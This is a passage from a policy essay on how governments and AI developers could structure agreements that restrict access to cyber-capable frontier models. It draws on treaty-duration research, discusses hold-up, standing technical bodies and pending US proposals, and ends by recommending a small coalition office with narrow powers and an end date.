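The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a standing body, which has running costs, is cheaper than an ad hoc coalition only when terms change fast.

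Adding members also makes each round of negotiation harder. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) explains that two-party agreements may be easier to replace because transaction costs generally rise with the number of parties. If five governments each negotiated separately with three developers, they would need 15 deals for every new generation of models.

Short terms may make bargaining quicker. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) compared a random sample of agreements and found that those without an end date took twice as long to negotiate. Negotiators probably fight less over terms they can soon revisit. Governments may also choose short agreements for simpler matters, which would explain some of the difference.

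### The hold-up problem

Frequent renegotiation creates a second problem, which economists call hold-up. Once one party has made an investment that depends on the deal, the other can demand more.

Suppose a security vendor is considering building a product on a restricted model. The work would cost 50 units, and the product would earn 80 before paying for access. Before building it, the vendor would pay at most 30 for access. Afterward, the 50 is already spent, so the vendor would pay up to 80 to keep access. If the developer asks for 40 at the next renegotiation, the vendor pays and loses 10 units overall. A vendor that expects this won't build the product, and the hospitals it would have served will go without it.

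The demand need not be for money. Koremenos notes that the United States could get what it wanted from a country receiving its food aid by threatening to end the aid. An ally that has built its cyber defences around an American model would be vulnerable to the same pressure.

Developers are vulnerable as well. By the time officials ask for changes, a developer has already paid to train the model, and the model loses value every week as rivals catch up. The developer therefore has a strong reason to accept terms it would have refused before training.

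So short agreements, which help with uncertainty, make hold-up worse, because each renegotiation is another chance to demand more. The parties can reduce this conflict by setting different durations for different provisions. They could review the list of restricted models every three months, but fix prices, notice periods and a partner's approval for a year or two. Anthropic's October programme partly does this by letting approval cover new models.

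### What governments do in practice

In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2016) tested these ideas on 234 agreements drawn at random from the United Nations Treaty Series, dating from 1925 to 2004 and covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. About 60% involved high uncertainty about how cooperation would turn out, and most had an end date. The share was just over half for environmental agreements and more than 80% for economic ones. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos, 2005), end dates were more common where uncertainty and risk aversion were greater, and less common where they were more burdensome.

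The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 shows how an end date can make a deal possible. It set export quotas to raise and stabilise the price of coffee. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers with fast-growing harvests wanted room to expand. They could all accept the quotas because the agreement would expire. Governments changed the shares in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's fell from 39.2% to 30.8%. Cooperation lasted about 25 years through successive agreements.

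The average agreement in the sample lets members withdraw and creates no intergovernmental body, according to the book's opening chapter, *(Re)discovering the continent*. Governments evidently cooperate a great deal without one. But the coffee agreements went six to eight years between quota changes, which left plenty of time to organise a conference, whereas frontier models make large gains about every three and a half months.

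### Do the 2026 rounds fit the theory?

Koremenos would predict some of what happened in 2026. Nobody knew how much harm the new models could do, and most of the government-backed restrictions were short-term. The parties also learned from experience. After six months of running Glasswing, Anthropic replaced terms for one model with a programme meant to cover later ones. Haftel and Thompson (2018), in *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?*, argue that governments likewise reopen investment treaties when they learn more about the legal and political consequences.

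The theory fits less well in other ways. In Koremenos's model, the parties resolve their uncertainty and can then settle on permanent terms. With AI, uncertainty returns with every model generation, so the coffee agreements are a better comparison than the nuclear treaty. The model also assumes that both sides share beliefs about what they don't know. But in 2026 US officials kept their threshold classified and the rest of their framework unpublished, while Anthropic redacted much of the evidence it gave to METR.

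Bargaining power also matters more here than in the model, where renegotiation reflects new information but not changes in bargaining strength. Commerce shifted that power in one evening by making Anthropic's sales depend on a licence. The deal that followed may reflect which side was better able to wait more than how dangerous Fable 5 was.

The number of cyberattacks also depends on patching, rival models and the attackers' own plans, so three months of data will rarely show whether a restriction prevented any. By Koremenos's reasoning, this noise is a reason for longer terms. The parties can partly avoid the problem by basing each review on things they can observe quickly, such as test scores, completed repairs and the strength of open-weight models.

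### Handing decisions to a standing technical body

A standing body would make each round of renegotiation less work because it would already have staff, secure computers and agreed tests when a new model arrived. Governments would negotiate the purpose and the voting rules, then let the body update a technical annex within limits they had set.

Toh and Jain compare three ways to decide which tier of access a system belongs in. Developers can classify their own models, which is fast but leaves nobody to check the result. Legislators can set thresholds by law, which carries more authority but is slow and coarse. Toh and Jain prefer the third option, in which an independent body certifies each decision against published tests. Across borders, they suggest copying the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the technical standards that computers use to communicate online.

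That comparison may be too optimistic. Companies adopt internet standards because their products would otherwise fail to connect with everyone else's, but a developer that ignored an access standard would gain customers. The body would therefore need some power to enforce its decisions.

Enforcement powers would slow a standing institution down, at least in the United States. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that an agency can't rewrite binding rules at will. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, it normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons. Congress could have the agency consult fully on the method for assessing models, then apply it to each new model without consulting again. Deciding whether a model matches the reference model would then take days, though changing the tests would take longer.

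### Bills and blueprints

Congress could also give the executive an explicit but limited power to restrict models. The Center for American Progress proposes a temporary one, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. These safeguards would apply whichever law an official relied on, and would also cover open-weight models. The think tank argues for disclosure because, under secret rules, the White House could, for example, approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart.

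The congressional override would probably be the weakest of these safeguards. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1983, Congress can cancel an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. An automatic end date protects companies better because the restriction ends even if Congress does nothing. Ordinary court review may come too late, as it did for the customer who sued over the June order, so the law would need to set a deadline for a first ruling.

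Two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, address parts of this problem. In August the Center for American Progress described both as recently introduced, early attempts. The Frontier Act comes from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, who had released a draft called the Great American AI Act in June. If a bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors have to introduce it again.

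OpenAI's blueprint of 2 June, a proposal rather than a bill, would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if the evaluation missed its deadline. Khan observes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. With about five frontier developers each releasing a model every 49 days, CAISI would have to carry out about 35 evaluations a year. At 14 days each, these would occupy at least one team all year and a second for part of it.

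Eight days later, Anthropic published a stricter proposal, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. It would let the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests. Two days after that, the Commerce Department stopped Anthropic's release without any such process.

Khan's main worry about OpenAI's blueprint is that Congress might cancel state AI laws before the federal system meant to replace them is ready. That system relies on tests and definitions nobody has yet agreed on, so developers might face neither set of rules for years. Khan cites a 2022 law on reporting serious cyber incidents as a precedent. Four years after Congress passed it, officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report.

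### Company programmes and keeping options open

Companies can avoid most of these delays by running access programmes themselves, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. In the example, a round would be quick because one company makes the decision. This is partly because the people affected, including attackers' potential victims and the firms still waiting for access, have no vote.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) recommend that governments avoid heavy regulation for now but spend freely on the ability to regulate later. They want governments to hire experts, set up secure testing and create flexible legal powers before these are needed. These preparations take years, so a government that waits for clear evidence of danger will probably start too late. They also warn that regulation is hard to change and that early rules can miss their target. In 1992, Congress passed a law on home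 audio taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete.

Winter and Bullock published the essay in April, and events in June supported part of their argument, when a government without a tested procedure turned to an export rule written for other purposes. But preparation alone doesn't determine who gets the next model, and officials were already making such decisions by the summer. Winter and Bullock's approach is most convincing for the parts that any later system would need, such as testers, secure facilities and a way to hear appeals.

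### How an institution could make things worse

A standing body that can update its own standards has a lot of discretion. Khan warns that this leaves it open to influence from the participants who know the technology best, usually the developers. They could favour tests that suit their own models, or requirements that only large companies can afford. An ad hoc coalition is open to the same influence, but a bad decision by a standing body may last longer.

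Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, is more worried about the security agencies. In *Locked Down* (Leicht), written in early August, he argues that controls on AI tend to start as overreach, soften after protests and then partly remain. Classification speeds this up. Once the important information is secret, only the intelligence agencies can claim to understand it, and they can use that claim to argue for a larger role. An agency that sees every model first can also delay a release by taking a little longer over its tests, without refusing the release.

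Leicht thinks such control could last because governments can use the strongest AI to monitor everyone else's. He doesn't expect to prevent it, since the security risks are real and politicians will act on them. He wants to spread the power by keeping civilian agencies such as CAISI involved, protecting whistleblowers and relying on outside evaluators whose expertise the government can't easily match. He also wants Congress to pass a modest law quickly, because legislatures acting in a crisis often hand the executive more power, as he says happened with the Patriot Act.

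Events since August support only part of his forecast. He wrote that no sane developer would again simply release a frontier model. In November, however, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to all its paying users without first limiting it to partners, although it may have consulted officials beforehand. But the White House framework stayed secret, so a standing body would need a duty to publish from the start.

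AI developers could also capture outside evaluators, who depend on them for access and often for permission to publish. Using both government and independent testers would at least make it harder for either to hide a bad result.

### A small body with narrow powers

An ad hoc coalition can probably keep deciding who belongs to it and what it is for, since those questions don't have to be reopened for every model. But it can't easily repeat the testing, vetting and appeals every few months. The best arrangement is therefore to keep the coalition and give it a small permanent staff to handle this work.

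That staff could run the agreed tests, keep the calendar of reviews and end dates, publish results, and maintain a panel of reviewers who can hear an appeal within seven days. It could decide whether a new model matches the reference model, but it should not be able to add new kinds of restriction, choose individual partners or extend its own powers. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute already have testers, so governments could begin with a joint office and a few reviewers without waiting for a treaty.

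The office should also have an end date. If governments had to renew its mandate every two years, they could change an office that had become too secretive or too close to the developers. A majority should be enough for renewal, because under consensus one hostile government could close the office. Partners' approvals and the rules on appeals should continue for six months after any lapse, so that no government can use the renewal vote to threaten the hospitals and vendors that depend on access.
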